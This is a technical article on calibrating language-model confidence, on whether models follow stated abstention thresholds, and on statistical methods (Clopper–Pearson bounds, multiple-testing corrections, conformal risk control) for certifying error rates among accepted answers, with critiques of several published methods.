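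If the expected calibration error is ε, the error rate among accepted answers can exceed the rate implied by their scores by up to ε divided by the acceptance rate. With ε at 2 percentage points, the excess is at most 2.5 points if the system accepts 80% of its answers, but it can reach 20 points if the system accepts 10%. The average calibration error is therefore less informative when the cutoff is stricter, and developers tend to choose strict cutoffs where errors matter most.

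Kalai and colleagues use a weather forecaster to describe weaker and stronger kinds of calibration. The weakest requires only that the average forecast match the overall share of rainy days. A stricter kind requires them to match on days when the forecast was above a given level. The strictest, which they credit to the statistician Dawid, requires a match at every level. The middle kind is enough to estimate the error rate among accepted answers at a single cutoff, since the average score of those answers then has to equal the share that are right.

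Calibration also depends on both the score and the set of questions. In the earlier example with easy and hard questions, answers above a cutoff of 0.8 were 97% right on one set and 69% right on the other, so the score cannot be calibrated on both.

### Are models' ratings of their own answers calibrated?

Anthropic's 2022 paper on P(True) found that larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions presented in a suitable format. Models trained further on human feedback looked miscalibrated, but tuning a single *temperature*, a number that sharpens or flattens all the probabilities, largely corrected this. The researchers also trained models to predict whether they would know an answer, but these predictions were less well calibrated on new kinds of tasks.

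Recent results for confidence stated in words or numbers are much worse. The OpenAI model mentioned earlier, which was right on about 82% of the answers it rated near 98, is a fairly mild case. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, asked open models for the probability that their answers were correct. The released version of the 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 gave 99% of its answers a probability of 0.9 or more. Six other open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, from four developers, did so for between 87% and 97% of their answers. When told never to abstain, the models in the main comparison answered between 35% and 61% of the questions correctly. Even if Tulu 3 was right on 61%, more than a third of the answers it rated 0.9 or more would be wrong.

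P(True), which is calculated from the probabilities the model assigns to "true" and "false" rather than from a confidence figure it states, ranked answers better. Its AUROC was between 0.66 and 0.83 in Moon's main comparison, but it was still not a probability of being right. A cutoff of 0.75 on the raw value did worse than always abstaining, and the reported score implies that at least 35% of the accepted answers were wrong.

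Some of the overconfidence seems to arise late in training. Moon compared models before and after preference optimisation, which trains a model to give responses that people or other models rate more highly. On multiple-choice questions, the gap between confidence and accuracy grew from about 16 to 25 percentage points, while accuracy hardly changed. Correcting the temperature removed nearly all of the difference between the two stages, much as in 2022, but fitting the temperature requires questions with known answers.

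The score can also change with small details of the checking prompt. In *Score × Decoder*, Cheng, Lin and Yang (2026) had a small Qwen model judge its own mathematics answers and found that its judgements were better calibrated when a countdown from 50 to 1 came before the verdict. Evidence that a self-rating is calibrated therefore applies only to the model and prompt tested.

### Do models follow a stated threshold?

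Even a model with well-calibrated beliefs has to act on them. Moon's study, from November 2026, separates having calibrated beliefs from acting on them. It covers 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters: OLMo 3, OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3, each at three stages of training after the initial one. As a further check, Moon tested eight other open models, two of them with 32 billion parameters. The models answered 1,000 short factual questions, half from the trivia collection TriviaQA and half from PopQA, which asks about both famous and obscure subjects. Moon fixed the main hypotheses before grading the replies. A language model graded them, and its grades agreed with checked labels on 97% of a random sample of 240.

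The basic prompt told the model to abstain if its probability of being correct was below t, and said that an abstention would earn t. On 500 of the questions, Moon also tried adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The table gives the percentage of questions on which the models abstained.

| Model | Basic prompt, t = 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.9 | With added line, t = 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.9 |
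|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the 12 main versions | 24 | 20 | 19 | 93 | 91 | 92 |
| OLMo 3 7B, released version | 80 | 70 | 68 | 97 | 97 | 98 |
| Tulu 3 8B, released version | 8 | 4 | 3 | 82 | 76 | 78 |
| Qwen3-14B | 19 | 17 | 19 | 63 | 66 | 66 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 17 | 16 | 14 | 38 | 40 | 41 |

The added line raised average abstention at t = 0.75 from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 barely changed average abstention, and under the basic prompt it fell by 5.5 points, although the instruction calls for more abstention at a higher threshold. Abstention can't rise much from 93%, but Phi-4 and three other models were well below 100% and still changed by at most 3.4 points.

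Other wordings of the same threshold gave very different abstention rates. At t = 0.75, average abstention was 24% with a stated penalty of 3 points, 35% and 10% with two paraphrases of the rule, and 9% with an added request for a short reply. When the prompt had no threshold but included a sentence allowing the model to say "I don't know", average abstention was 55%.

Individual decisions were inconsistent too. If a model's beliefs don't depend on the threshold, it should never decline a question at a low threshold and then answer it at a higher one. Under the basic prompt, each version made this kind of reversal on between 1% and 40% of its questions across five thresholds, with an average of 13.5%. Moon acknowledges that the stated threshold might change a model's beliefs, or that some reversals might be noise.

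With the basic prompt at t = 0.75, all 12 versions scored worse than they would have by always abstaining. For the four released versions, the reported scores and abstention rates imply that between 38% and 49% of the answers each gave were wrong. Following the rule with accurate beliefs would have kept that share to at most 25%.

Moon then supplied the probability directly. For each of 50 questions, Moon showed the model its own answer, stated the chance that it was correct, repeated the rule and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. The 12 versions averaged 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly. Some versions still gave weight to their own P(True), so the test does not fully isolate the failure to compare the stated probability with the threshold. Qwen3-14B scored 0.46, yet the table above shows that its decisions about its own answers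 hardly changed with the threshold.

These are small models answering short factual questions, and the four leading models in the *Nature* study did abstain more as t rose. But larger models can still badly misjudge how often to abstain. According to Moon's summary of *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions when the threshold was only 10%. The questions had four options, so even a random guess had a 25% chance of being right.

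Training may help models follow a threshold. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) trains models to adjust their decisions to a target in the prompt, after an earlier method failed to make behaviour vary with the target. Moon trained OLMo 3 to abstain at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. The model then answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, an easier threshold it had not seen. Training at four thresholds fixed most of that inconsistency, but adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt at a threshold of 0.75 still raised the share of questions answered from about 5% to 93%. Qwen2.5-7B learned more from the same kind of training, so the failure on OLMo 3 is not a general limit.

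### Applying the cutoff outside the model

Software can compare a score with a threshold without any of these problems. Moon had each model answer every question, computed P(True) for the answer, and converted it to a probability by *isotonic regression*, which uses labelled answers to fit a curve that never goes down from the raw score to the share of right answers. The system released an answer only if this probability exceeded t. Moon fitted the curve on four-fifths of the 500 questions and applied it to the remaining fifth, repeating this for each fifth so that no question's probability depended on its own label.

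The table compares this cutoff with the prompt that included the added line, averaged over the 12 versions.

| t | Error limit if the rule works (1 − t) | Prompt with added line: answered | Wrong among answered | External cutoff: answered | Wrong among answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 7% | 18% | 46% | 29% |
| 0.75 | 25% | 9% | 16% | 17% | 18% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 8% | 19% | 4% | 11% |

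The error rate fell as the threshold rose with the external cutoff, but stayed between 16% and 19% with the prompt. That range is needlessly strict at t = 0.5 and nearly twice the limit at t = 0.9. Under the scoring rule stated in the prompt, the external cutoff did clearly better at 0.5, where it answered far more questions. The difference was too small to be sure of at 0.75 and small at 0.9. The 11% in the last row comes from only about 20 answers per version, so the true rate could be above or below 10%.

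The result depended heavily on having enough labelled answers. For the released OLMo 3 at t = 0.75, a curve fitted on 100 labelled answers still gave a negative score on average, meaning that more than a quarter of the accepted answers were wrong. With 200 labels the average score was positive, and with 2,540 it was slightly higher.

The error rate also depended on which dataset supplied the labels. When Moon fitted the curve on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA at t = 0.75, the system answered 29% of the questions, and the reported scores imply that about 48% of those answers were wrong, almost double the 25% limit. With the curve fitted on PopQA and applied to TriviaQA, the system was too cautious. It answered only 11% of the questions and got about 11% of those answers wrong. The curve never goes down, so refitting it cannot reverse the order of any two answers. Both results came from a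 shift in where the 0.75 threshold falls on the raw scale.

### What a calibrated score would buy

A reliably calibrated score would be more useful than a single tested cutoff. A hospital and a quiz app could use the same score with different error limits, setting c at 0.01 and 0.3 respectively. If a company's costs changed, perhaps because human review became cheaper, it could move its cutoff the same day. It could also use Chow's method to estimate its error rate from the scores alone, and track that estimate as traffic changed.

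All of this depends on the scores being accurate for answers that nobody has labelled, which can't be checked from the scores alone. In the example with 1,000 answers, the top 100 scored 0.95 whether 95 or 75 of them were right. Telling these cases apart requires labelled answers from above the cutoff, because scores can be well calibrated below it and still be wrong above it.

To check calibration above the cutoff, a developer samples answers that pass it and counts how many are wrong. The fraction that are wrong estimates the error rate among accepted answers. A statistical test can turn that estimate into a bound, and the test works equally well if the score isn't a probability.

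## How can labelled examples turn a cutoff into an error bound?

The simplest case is a cutoff fixed before anyone has seen any labels, such as the 0.7 that AWS suggests for its grounding check. People can label the answers it accepts on fresh queries, then calculate an upper limit on the error rate from the number of accepted answers and how many of them are wrong. If that limit is at or below the target error rate, the cutoff is certified for that target.

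### From two counts to an upper limit

The usual calculation is the Clopper–Pearson bound (1934), which rules out every error rate that would make the observed number of errors too unlikely.

Suppose the system accepts 59 answers and all 59 are right. If the true error rate were 5%, each accepted answer would have a 95% chance of being right, and the chance of all 59 being right would be 0.95^59, or 4.8%. At any higher error rate, the chance would be smaller. So a developer who announces "at most 5% wrong" only if all 59 answers are right will make a false announcement less than one time in twenty, which is what 95% confidence means here.

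With some errors in the sample, the reasoning is the same but the sum is longer. If k of n accepted answers are wrong, the upper limit is the error rate R that solves

Σ (from j = 0 to k) C(n, j) × R^j × (1 − R)^(n−j) = δ

The left side is the binomial probability of seeing k or fewer errors when the true error rate is R. When k = 0, the solution is R = 1 − δ^(1/n).

With 200 labelled accepted answers and a true error rate of 5%, the expected number of errors is 10, and the chance of 4 or fewer is 2.6%. Finding 4 errors is therefore enough to certify a 5% target at 95% confidence, with an upper limit of about 4.5% on the error rate. Finding 5 errors is not enough, even though the observed error rate is only 2.5%, because the chance of 5 or fewer is 6.2%. The upper limit is then about 5.2%.

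| Wrong answers among those accepted | Accepted answers needed to certify 5% | Accepted answers needed to certify 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |
| 5 | 208 | 1,049 |
| 10 | 336 | 1,693 |

All these figures are for 95% confidence. Certifying an error rate of at most 0.1% takes at least 2,995 accepted answers with no errors. The minimum number of answers is about 3 divided by the target error rate.

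Planning for the minimum of 59 accepted answers is usually a mistake, because a good system can easily fail a test that allows no errors. A system with a true error rate of 1% has only a 55% chance of passing. With 200 accepted answers and up to 4 errors allowed, it passes about 95% of the time.

The error bound holds whatever the score measures. In *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, Dong and Shinnou prove this by sorting every query into one of three outcomes: the system withholds its answer, accepts a right answer, or accepts a wrong one. If the queries are independent draws from one source, the three probabilities are the same for every query. Each accepted answer is then wrong with the same probability, independently of the others, so the number of errors among the accepted answers follows the binomial distribution. The score only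 determines which answers are accepted, so even a random score gives a valid bound, though it may be too high to be useful.

If the cutoff is fixed in advance, people only have to label the accepted answers. If the system accepts 40% of queries, then 500 queries produce about 200 answers to check. The developer should also choose the number of queries beforehand, because checking after every batch and stopping at the first pass gives a system whose error rate is too high several chances to pass by chance.

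Some papers replace the binomial sum with Hoeffding's inequality, which adds √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) to the observed error rate. This bound is easier to compute but much looser for small error rates. Certifying an error rate of at most 5% at 95% confidence takes 600 error-free answers with Hoeffding's inequality and 59 with the exact calculation. *Cross-Domain Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Prediction* (2026) compares Hoeffding's bound with a tighter one on a small dataset of user requests. At a 10% error target, the system could accept 3.4% of the requests under Hoeffding's bound and 18.5% under the tighter one.

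### The best-looking cutoff is partly lucky

Most developers want the loosest cutoff that meets the target, and the natural way to find it is to try many on the labelled answers and keep the loosest that passes. Each cutoff's observed error rate differs from its true rate by chance, and this search favours cutoffs whose observed rates are too low. Cieślak and Czyżewski (2026), in *The Price of Choice in Selective Prediction*, call this a winner's curse. They study the reverse problem, in which an auditor wants to disprove a vendor's claim that *some* setting of a system meets a standard, and so must show that every setting fails.

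In *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*, Zhou and Wang (2026) tested the natural approach, which is to choose the loosest cutoff whose observed error rate on labelled examples is within the target. In each trial, they generated 200 labelled calibration examples, chose a cutoff this way, and checked it on 5,000 new examples from the same source. With a 5% target, the error rate on the new examples exceeded 5% in 49% to 73% of trials, depending on how many errors the underlying system made. The researchers point out that these results contradict no theorem, because the rule never had a guarantee. The harm comes from reporting such a system as "risk-controlled".

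Comparing the target with the Clopper–Pearson limit instead of the observed rate helps a great deal but doesn't fully solve the problem. Suppose a score is no better than a random number, slightly more than 5% of answers are wrong at every cutoff, and a team has 200 labelled answers. If the team tests one cutoff chosen in advance at 95% confidence, it will wrongly certify a 5% error rate at most one time in twenty. If it tries every possible cutoff, it will find one that passes whenever the 59 top-scoring answers contain no error, the top 93 at most one, the top 124 at most two, the top 153 at most three, or the top 181 at most four. The chance that at least one of these happens is about 12%, and it rises with more labelled answers because there are more opportunities to pass.

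Published methods do not always correct for searching over many cutoffs. *Symmetry-Aware Likelihood-Orbit Aggregation for Selective Left-Right Claim Verification* (2026) scans many cutoffs with uncorrected limits and states that it therefore claims no finite-sample guarantee. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) acknowledges that certifying the selected cutoffs requires a correction, but uses the uncorrected version in its main experiments because observed errors stayed within the target. The correction barely reduced the number of accepted answers on two easier sets of questions, but reduced it substantially on two harder ones, where the error rate was already close to the target.

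### Correcting for the search

The crudest correction for trying K cutoffs is to make each test stricter, using δ/K instead of δ. The chance that any bad cutoff passes is then at most K × δ/K = δ. This is the *union bound*, and statisticians call the resulting rule the Bonferroni correction. With 20 cutoffs and an overall confidence of 95%, the minimum error-free sample for a 5% target rises from 59 accepted answers to 117. With 200 accepted answers, a cutoff can pass with at most 2 errors, compared with 4 in a single test.

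Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, reduce the number of tests with a binary search:

1. Sort the m labelled examples by score and place the cutoff at the middle one.
2. Compute the binomial upper limit for the examples at or above the cutoff, with δ divided by the number of steps, which is log₂ m rounded up.
3. If the limit is below the target, move halfway towards the loosest cutoff still in play. If not, move halfway towards the strictest.
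4. After the last step, return the final cutoff together with its limit.

With 5,000 examples, the search takes 13 steps, so each test uses δ/13 instead of the δ/5,000 required to try every cutoff. The final error bound can exceed the target if the score ranks answers poorly, so a user has to check the bound before relying on the cutoff.

The proof adds up the chance of a false limit over the steps as if each step's cutoff were fixed, but every cutoff after the first depends on earlier results. For a preset list of cutoffs, the argument still works if the error rate never falls as the cutoff loosens. Under that condition, wrongly rejecting a good cutoff leaves only good cutoffs to search, so a bad cutoff can pass only after a run of correct decisions, and there is only one such run. Without that condition, the proof would need to allow for every cutoff the search might have reached.

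Geifman and El-Yaniv tried the method on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, using about 5,000 images for calibration and 5,000 for testing, with δ = 0.001. At a 1% target, the system accepted 78.6% of test images and got 0.92% of them wrong. At 5%, it accepted 96.0% and got 4.86% wrong. Both test error rates were below their targets, but the reported limits are too tight for the stated confidence. At the 1% target, the system misclassified about 31 of some 3,900 accepted calibration images. The paper reports a limit of 0.99%, but the binomial formula with δ = 0.001/13 gives about 1.5%.

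*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) treats the choice of cutoff as a multiple hypothesis testing problem. For each candidate cutoff, it uses the labelled data to test the hypothesis that the error rate is above α. For error rates among accepted answers, the test uses the same binomial calculation. Any multiple testing method works if it keeps the chance of even one false rejection below δ. The user can then choose any cutoff whose hypothesis is rejected, even by looking at the same data again.

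Bonferroni is one such method. Another is *fixed-sequence testing*, which avoids dividing δ at all:

1. Before looking at the calibration data, list the candidate cutoffs in order, normally from strictest to loosest.
2. Test the first one at the full δ.
3. If it passes, test the next, also at the full δ.
4. Stop at the first failure and use the last cutoff that passed.

This works because the procedure can return a bad cutoff, one whose true error rate exceeds α, only if it gets past the first bad cutoff on the list. The chance of that is at most δ, however many cutoffs come later and whether or not the error rate rises smoothly along the list. A poor order only makes the procedure stop too soon. In experiments by Angelopoulos and colleagues, fixed-sequence testing did much better than Bonferroni.

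The method is weakest at the start of the list, where a very strict cutoff may accept too few calibration answers to certify a low error rate, even if all of them are right. At a 5% target and 95% confidence, a list that begins with a cutoff accepting 40 answers always fails at its first test. In an image-recognition experiment with a 15% target, Angelopoulos and colleagues dropped all cutoffs that accepted fewer than 25 images. They also describe a version with several starting points, each tested at δ divided by the number of starts. *I-CALM* (2026) applies this version to answers from language models.

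Balaji (2026), in *Certified by Abstention*, tried starting at the first cutoff that passes. On solutions to primary-school mathematics problems, this raised the average acceptance rate from 21% under Bonferroni to 43%, but Balaji notes that the method has no validity proof because its starting point depends on the data. Balaji's alternative fixes the cutoffs on separate training data and starts at the smallest accepted set that could possibly pass, with the exact starting rule settled by simulation before calibration. At a demanding target, three-quarters of each model's ordinary error rate, this alternative raised average acceptance from 5% under Bonferroni to 16%.

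A team can avoid correcting for the number of cutoffs it tried by splitting its labelled examples. It uses one part to choose a cutoff by any method, fixes that cutoff, and runs the single-cutoff test on the other part. That test can use the full δ because its labels played no part in the choice. Splitting also accounts for anything else the team may have tuned, such as the prompt or the weights in a combined score, which a correction for the number of cutoffs doesn't. The disadvantages are that fewer labels remain for the final test and that, if the cutoff fails, the team needs new labels to test another, because reusing the same ones would again mean searching over cutoffs on the test data.

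### COIN

*COIN* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) applies these ideas to question answering with language models. AAAI, a major AI conference, published it in March 2026. The method gives each answer an uncertainty score, so here a lower score means more trust. For each candidate cutoff, it counts the accepted calibration answers and the errors among them, then computes a Clopper–Pearson or Hoeffding limit. It looks for the loosest cutoff whose limit stays within the target.

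The researchers tested it on 10,956 multiple-choice questions from CommonsenseQA, 2,000 open questions from TriviaQA and 218 questions about images from MMVet. They set δ to 0.05, used half of each dataset for calibration, and repeated the random split 100 times. The average test error stayed below the target for all the targets they tried, which ranged from about 15% to 35% on the two text datasets. This held even when they calibrated on a tenth of the data.

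They report *power*, the share of right answers that the system releases, rather than the acceptance rate. With Qwen2.5-14B on CommonsenseQA, power was 0.85 at a target of 15%, 0.36 higher than with an earlier method, conformal alignment. Power reached 1 at a target of 19%, but a system could meet that target by answering everything, since the same model got only 16.8% of CommonsenseQA questions wrong without abstaining in Dong and Shinnou's tests.

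COIN's appendix proves that the limit holds at one fixed cutoff, but the proof does not cover choosing the cutoff. COIN argues that the choice needs no correction because the error rate typically rises as the cutoff loosens. But the random score in the earlier example has a constant error rate, which satisfies the condition of never falling, and scanning all its cutoffs still produced a false certificate 12% of the time.

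The paper's formula is stricter than a plain scan because it requires every tighter cutoff to pass as well. With a preset list of cutoffs and a sensible starting point, this would be fixed-sequence testing, which is valid. But if the formula were applied literally to every possible cutoff, it would never return one for a target error rate below 95%. The tightest cutoff accepts a single answer, and even if that answer is right, the upper limit on the error rate is 95%. The implementation section describes a different procedure, the uncorrected scan, which takes the loosest cutoff whose own limit meets the target. The experiments did release answers, so they can't have followed the formula literally.

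Wang and colleagues, including several of COIN's researchers, later found a related fault in another method, which targets the error rate averaged over calibration sets. They constructed an exact example with independent draws in which choosing the loosest cutoff that looks acceptable pushes the error rate above the target.

### Dong and Shinnou's method

Dong and Shinnou propose a very similar procedure, called CIC, and they do prove a theorem about the choice of cutoff. The theorem requires fixing a list of K cutoffs before anyone sees the calibration results and testing each at level δ/K. By the union bound, the loosest cutoff that passes then has an error rate of at most α with probability at least 1 − δ.

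Dong and Shinnou ran a different procedure. They say they use fixed-sequence testing with the full δ because the error rate changes almost steadily with the cutoff. But their printed algorithm tests every calibration score at the full δ and keeps the last one that passes. Fixed-sequence testing stops at the first failure and this algorithm doesn't, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. The same scan gave a 12% chance of a false certificate in the example with a random score. Dong and Shinnou acknowledge that the exact guarantee is "most cleanly stated" for a list fixed in advance.

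They tested seven open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on CommonsenseQA and TriviaQA. They used semantic entropy as the score and randomly split the data into equal halves 100 times. The table shows some of their results with Clopper–Pearson limits. The last two columns are averages over the splits that produced a cutoff.

| Model and dataset | Error rate with no abstention | Target | Splits with no cutoff | Observed error | Acceptance rate |
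|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, CommonsenseQA | 16.8% | 5% | 0 of 100 | 4.4% | 66% |
| | | 10% | 0 | 9.2% | 87% |
| Vicuna-13B, CommonsenseQA | 34.7% | 5% | 86 | 5.5% | 4% |
| | | 10% | 0 | 7.1% | 13% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, TriviaQA | 11.5% | 5% | 0 | 4.2% | 72% |
| Vicuna-7B, TriviaQA | 16.9% | 5% | 99 | 5.7% | 30% |
| | | 10% | 0 | 8.6% | 57% |

These results are useful for the stronger models. Qwen2.5-14B could answer two-thirds of the CommonsenseQA questions at about a quarter of its usual error rate. Vicuna-13B had to withhold nearly all its answers to reach a similar error rate, and often no cutoff passed.

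However, an average error rate below the target doesn't show that the guarantee holds for individual calibration sets. For Qwen2.5-14B at the 10% target, the observed error rate had a mean of 9.2% and a standard deviation of 0.7 points. If the results were roughly bell-shaped, about one split in eight had an error rate above 10%. Some of those will be due to chance in the test half, so they don't prove that the true rate was too high. Testing whether the guarantee holds would take a simulation in which the true rates are known.

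Correcting for testing several cutoffs would make little difference with a large calibration set. With 2,000 accepted answers and a 5% target, a cutoff passes a single test at 95% confidence if its observed error rate is at most about 4.2%. Testing 20 preset cutoffs, each at a significance level of δ/20 (0.25%), lowers that limit to about 3.7%. With only 200 accepted answers, the correction halves the limit, from 2% to 1%.

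### What the certificate promises

If the system is frozen and the labels are correct, a valid procedure has a probability of at least 1 − δ of returning either no cutoff or one whose long-run error rate among accepted answers is at most α. Calibration and future queries must be independent draws from the same source. Dong and Shinnou state their theorem for exchangeable data, but their proof uses independence, which the binomial distribution also requires.

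Returning no cutoff satisfies the guarantee, since a system that answers nothing makes no mistakes. The guarantee can therefore hold even when many of the cutoffs a procedure returns are bad, which Balaji calls validity by abstention. Suppose a procedure run at 95% confidence returns a cutoff for only one calibration set in ten. It may be wrong for 5% of all calibration sets, so up to half of the cutoffs it returns may be bad. In general, the chance that a returned cutoff is bad can be as high as δ, the allowed failure probability (5% here), divided by the probability that the procedure returns a cutoff.

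Balaji simulated this with known error rates and δ = 10%. In one setting, the procedure issued a certificate for only 0.4% of calibration sets, and 69% of those certificates were false. Across all settings, it issued a false certificate for at most 0.3% of calibration sets, far fewer than the 10% allowed. In seven of the eight settings, the median true error rate behind a false certificate exceeded the target by 4% to 12% of the target's value, which for a 10% target means an error rate of roughly 10.4% to 11.2%. The two Vicuna rows in the table with a 5% target may show the same effect. One row had cutoffs from 14 splits and the other from a single split, and the average error was above 5% in both.

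A team that gets no cutoff can't tell from that alone whether the system is too weak or the labels are too few. Dong and Shinnou describe an unattainable target as a limitation of the model and its score, which is often right, but a small calibration set can also make a target unattainable. Certifying a 5% error rate with 20 candidate cutoffs at 90% confidence requires at least 104 accepted answers, even if none is wrong. Balaji's seven calibration sets held 67 to 158 problems, and four held fewer than 104, so even a perfect model would have failed to get a cutoff on those four.

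The number of labels therefore has to be planned from the start, and it depends on how far the system's true error rate is below the target. If accepted answers are wrong half as often as the target allows, certifying a single preset cutoff takes roughly 210 labelled accepted answers for a 5% target, about 1,050 for 1%, and about 10,500 for 0.1%. Even then, certification can easily fail because of an unlucky sample. These numbers are modest when a program can grade the answers, as in school mathematics, but 1,050 labels take 175 hours if an expert spends ten minutes on each.

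If no cutoff passes, the team can collect more labels, improve the score, or accept a higher target error rate. Raising the target after seeing the results is another form of search, and whether it is safe depends on the correction used. With the union bound over a preset list of cutoffs, all the upper limits hold simultaneously with probability at least 1 − δ, so the team can choose its target after seeing them. Fixed-sequence testing certifies only the target the team chose at the start, so testing a new one requires fresh labels.

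## What do conformal methods guarantee about accepted answers?

The exact tests in the previous section bound the error rate of one particular cutoff with a stated confidence, and they need calibration and future queries to be independent draws. Conformal methods often need only exchangeability, but most of them bound an average over calibration sets. They also differ in what they count as an error, so a system can meet a conformal bound of 5% while a quarter of its accepted answers are wrong.

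### The rank argument

Vladimir Vovk and collaborators began developing conformal prediction in the late 1990s. It produces a set of candidate answers instead of a single answer. The usual version, split conformal prediction, works like this:

1. For each of n calibration questions, compute a score for the correct answer that is higher when the answer looks less plausible to the model, such as one minus the probability the model gives it.
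2. Sort these scores from smallest to largest and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. This is the cutoff.
3. For a new question, put every candidate answer that scores at or below the cutoff into the set.

With 99 calibration questions and α = 10%, the cutoff is the 90th smallest score. The correct answer to a new question also has an unknown score. If the 100 questions are exchangeable, that score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The set misses the correct answer only if that answer's score exceeds the cutoff, which requires it to be among the ten largest, so this happens at most 10% of the time.

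The guarantee holds for any model and any score, but a poor score makes the sets larger. With a 5% error target and fewer than 19 calibration questions, the position in step 2 doesn't exist, so the set has to include every candidate.

The guarantee for sets does not carry over to a selected group of cases, as Gui, Jin and Ren (2024) point out in *Conformal Alignment*. Suppose a developer releases an answer only when the set contains exactly one candidate. The sets miss the correct answer on 100 of 1,000 questions, as a 10% target allows, and 400 of the sets contain a single candidate. All 100 misses could be among those 400, which would make 25% of the released answers wrong.

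### Losses that move in one direction

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extend the rank argument from missed answers to other losses. The loss L(λ) of a case at cutoff λ can be any number up to some maximum B, on the condition that making the cutoff stricter never increases it. The procedure picks the loosest cutoff that satisfies

(L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α

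The extra B treats the new case as if it had the worst possible loss. The expected loss on the new case is then at most α, averaged over calibration sets and new cases.

The bound follows from comparing the real cutoff with an ideal one, the loosest cutoff at which the average loss over all n + 1 cases, including the new one, is at most α. This ideal cutoff depends only on the pooled cases, not on which of them is new. By exchangeability, the new case is equally likely to be any of them, so its expected loss at the ideal cutoff is at most α. The real procedure has no access to the new case's loss and uses the largest possible loss instead, so its cutoff is at least as strict as the ideal one. Since a stricter cutoff never increases the loss, the bound holds for the real cutoff too.

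Suppose the loss is 1 for a wrong accepted answer and 0 otherwise. With 999 calibration questions and α = 5%, the procedure allows up to 49 wrong accepted answers. A test of one preset cutoff at 95% confidence would allow only about 38, because it has to account for the chance that the calibration set contains unusually few wrong accepted answers.

A bound on the average error rate still allows the rate to exceed the target after some calibrations. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested such a bound on the share of diseased pixels that a model missed in images of gut polyps. They set a 10% target, calibrated on 1,000 images and tested on another 781, repeating the random split 1,000 times. The miss rate averaged 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. If the results were roughly bell-shaped, about 45% of the splits had a miss rate above 10%, though some of the variation between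 splits comes from the test images.

### Conformal abstention bounds the joint error rate

*Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2024) applies conformal risk control to a language model's decision to answer or abstain. In one version, the model gives its most likely answer, then generates ten more with some randomness. The verification score is the number of extra answers that the model judges to match the first. The loss is 1 if the system releases a wrong answer and 0 if it releases a right one or abstains. A stricter cutoff can only turn a released answer into an abstention, so the loss never rises as the cutoff gets stricter, and the conformal risk control theorem applies.

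The quantity this bounds is the joint error rate, because the average includes the queries on which the system abstained. The paper's introduction describes it as the "expected proportion of unfiltered hallucinations in the responses", which a reader could easily take for the accepted-answer error rate. To get that rate, one has to divide by the acceptance rate:

| Acceptance rate | Highest accepted-answer error rate that a 5% joint bound allows |
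|---|---|
| 80% | 6.25% |
| 50% | 10% |
| 20% | 25% |
| 5% | 100% |

With 1,000 queries, a 5% joint bound allows 50 wrong answers. If the system accepts 200 answers, those 50 make up a quarter of the answers users see.

The 25% is also close to the error rate to expect in practice. The procedure chooses the loosest cutoff that meets the target, so the joint error rate ends up close to the target. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that for independent draws and scores without ties, the expected loss is at least α − 2B/(n + 1). With 999 calibration questions, this puts the joint error rate between 4.8% and 5% on average, provided that the model would exceed 5% by answering everything. A system that accepts 20% of queries would then be wrong on 24% to 25% of those it accepts.

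A developer who wants at most 5% of accepted answers to be wrong could set the joint target at 1% if the system accepts a fifth of queries. But the stricter target lowers the acceptance rate, so the target has to be tightened again. If the score doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones well enough, the system ends up accepting nothing.

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues also consider how to turn the average into a bound for the deployed cutoff. The simplest way uses Markov's inequality, under which a non-negative quantity with a small average can't often be large. With a 5% target, this gives 90% confidence only that the joint error rate is below 50%. Calibrating separately on three parts of the data and keeping the strictest cutoff lowers that bound to about 13.6%. Upper confidence limits, like those in the previous section, work better, and the researchers tested three of them on Gemini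 Pro. They report that the calibrated systems kept the joint error rate within its bound on trivia questions and on a set of reasoning questions with longer answers. On the longer answers, counting matches led to fewer abstentions than using the model's own probabilities.

### Removing claims from an answer

Withholding a long answer because of one mistake can discard many correct claims. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, split an answer into claims, score each one, and delete those that score below a cutoff. They choose the cutoff so that, with probability at least 1 − α, every remaining claim is true.

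The rank argument applies once each calibration answer has a single number. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) defines this number as the smallest cutoff at and above which all the remaining claims follow from the known truth. Suppose an answer contains four claims, with scores of 0.9 (true), 0.7 (true), 0.6 (false) and 0.4 (true). Its number is just above 0.6, because any lower cutoff keeps the false claim. This cutoff also removes the true claim that scored 0.4.

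For each of 99 calibration answers, the procedure finds the lowest cutoff that removes every false claim. With α = 10%, it then uses the 90th smallest of these cutoffs for new answers. A new answer keeps a false claim only if it needs a higher cutoff, which happens at most 10% of the time.

An answer with no claims left counts as true because it contains nothing false. Suppose the cutoff deletes every claim from 500 of 1,000 answers, and 100 of the other 500 still contain a false claim. The 90% guarantee holds, but one in five of the non-empty answers contains a false claim. However, an answer with nine true claims and one false claim counts as a complete failure, so the share of individual claims that are false may be much lower than α.

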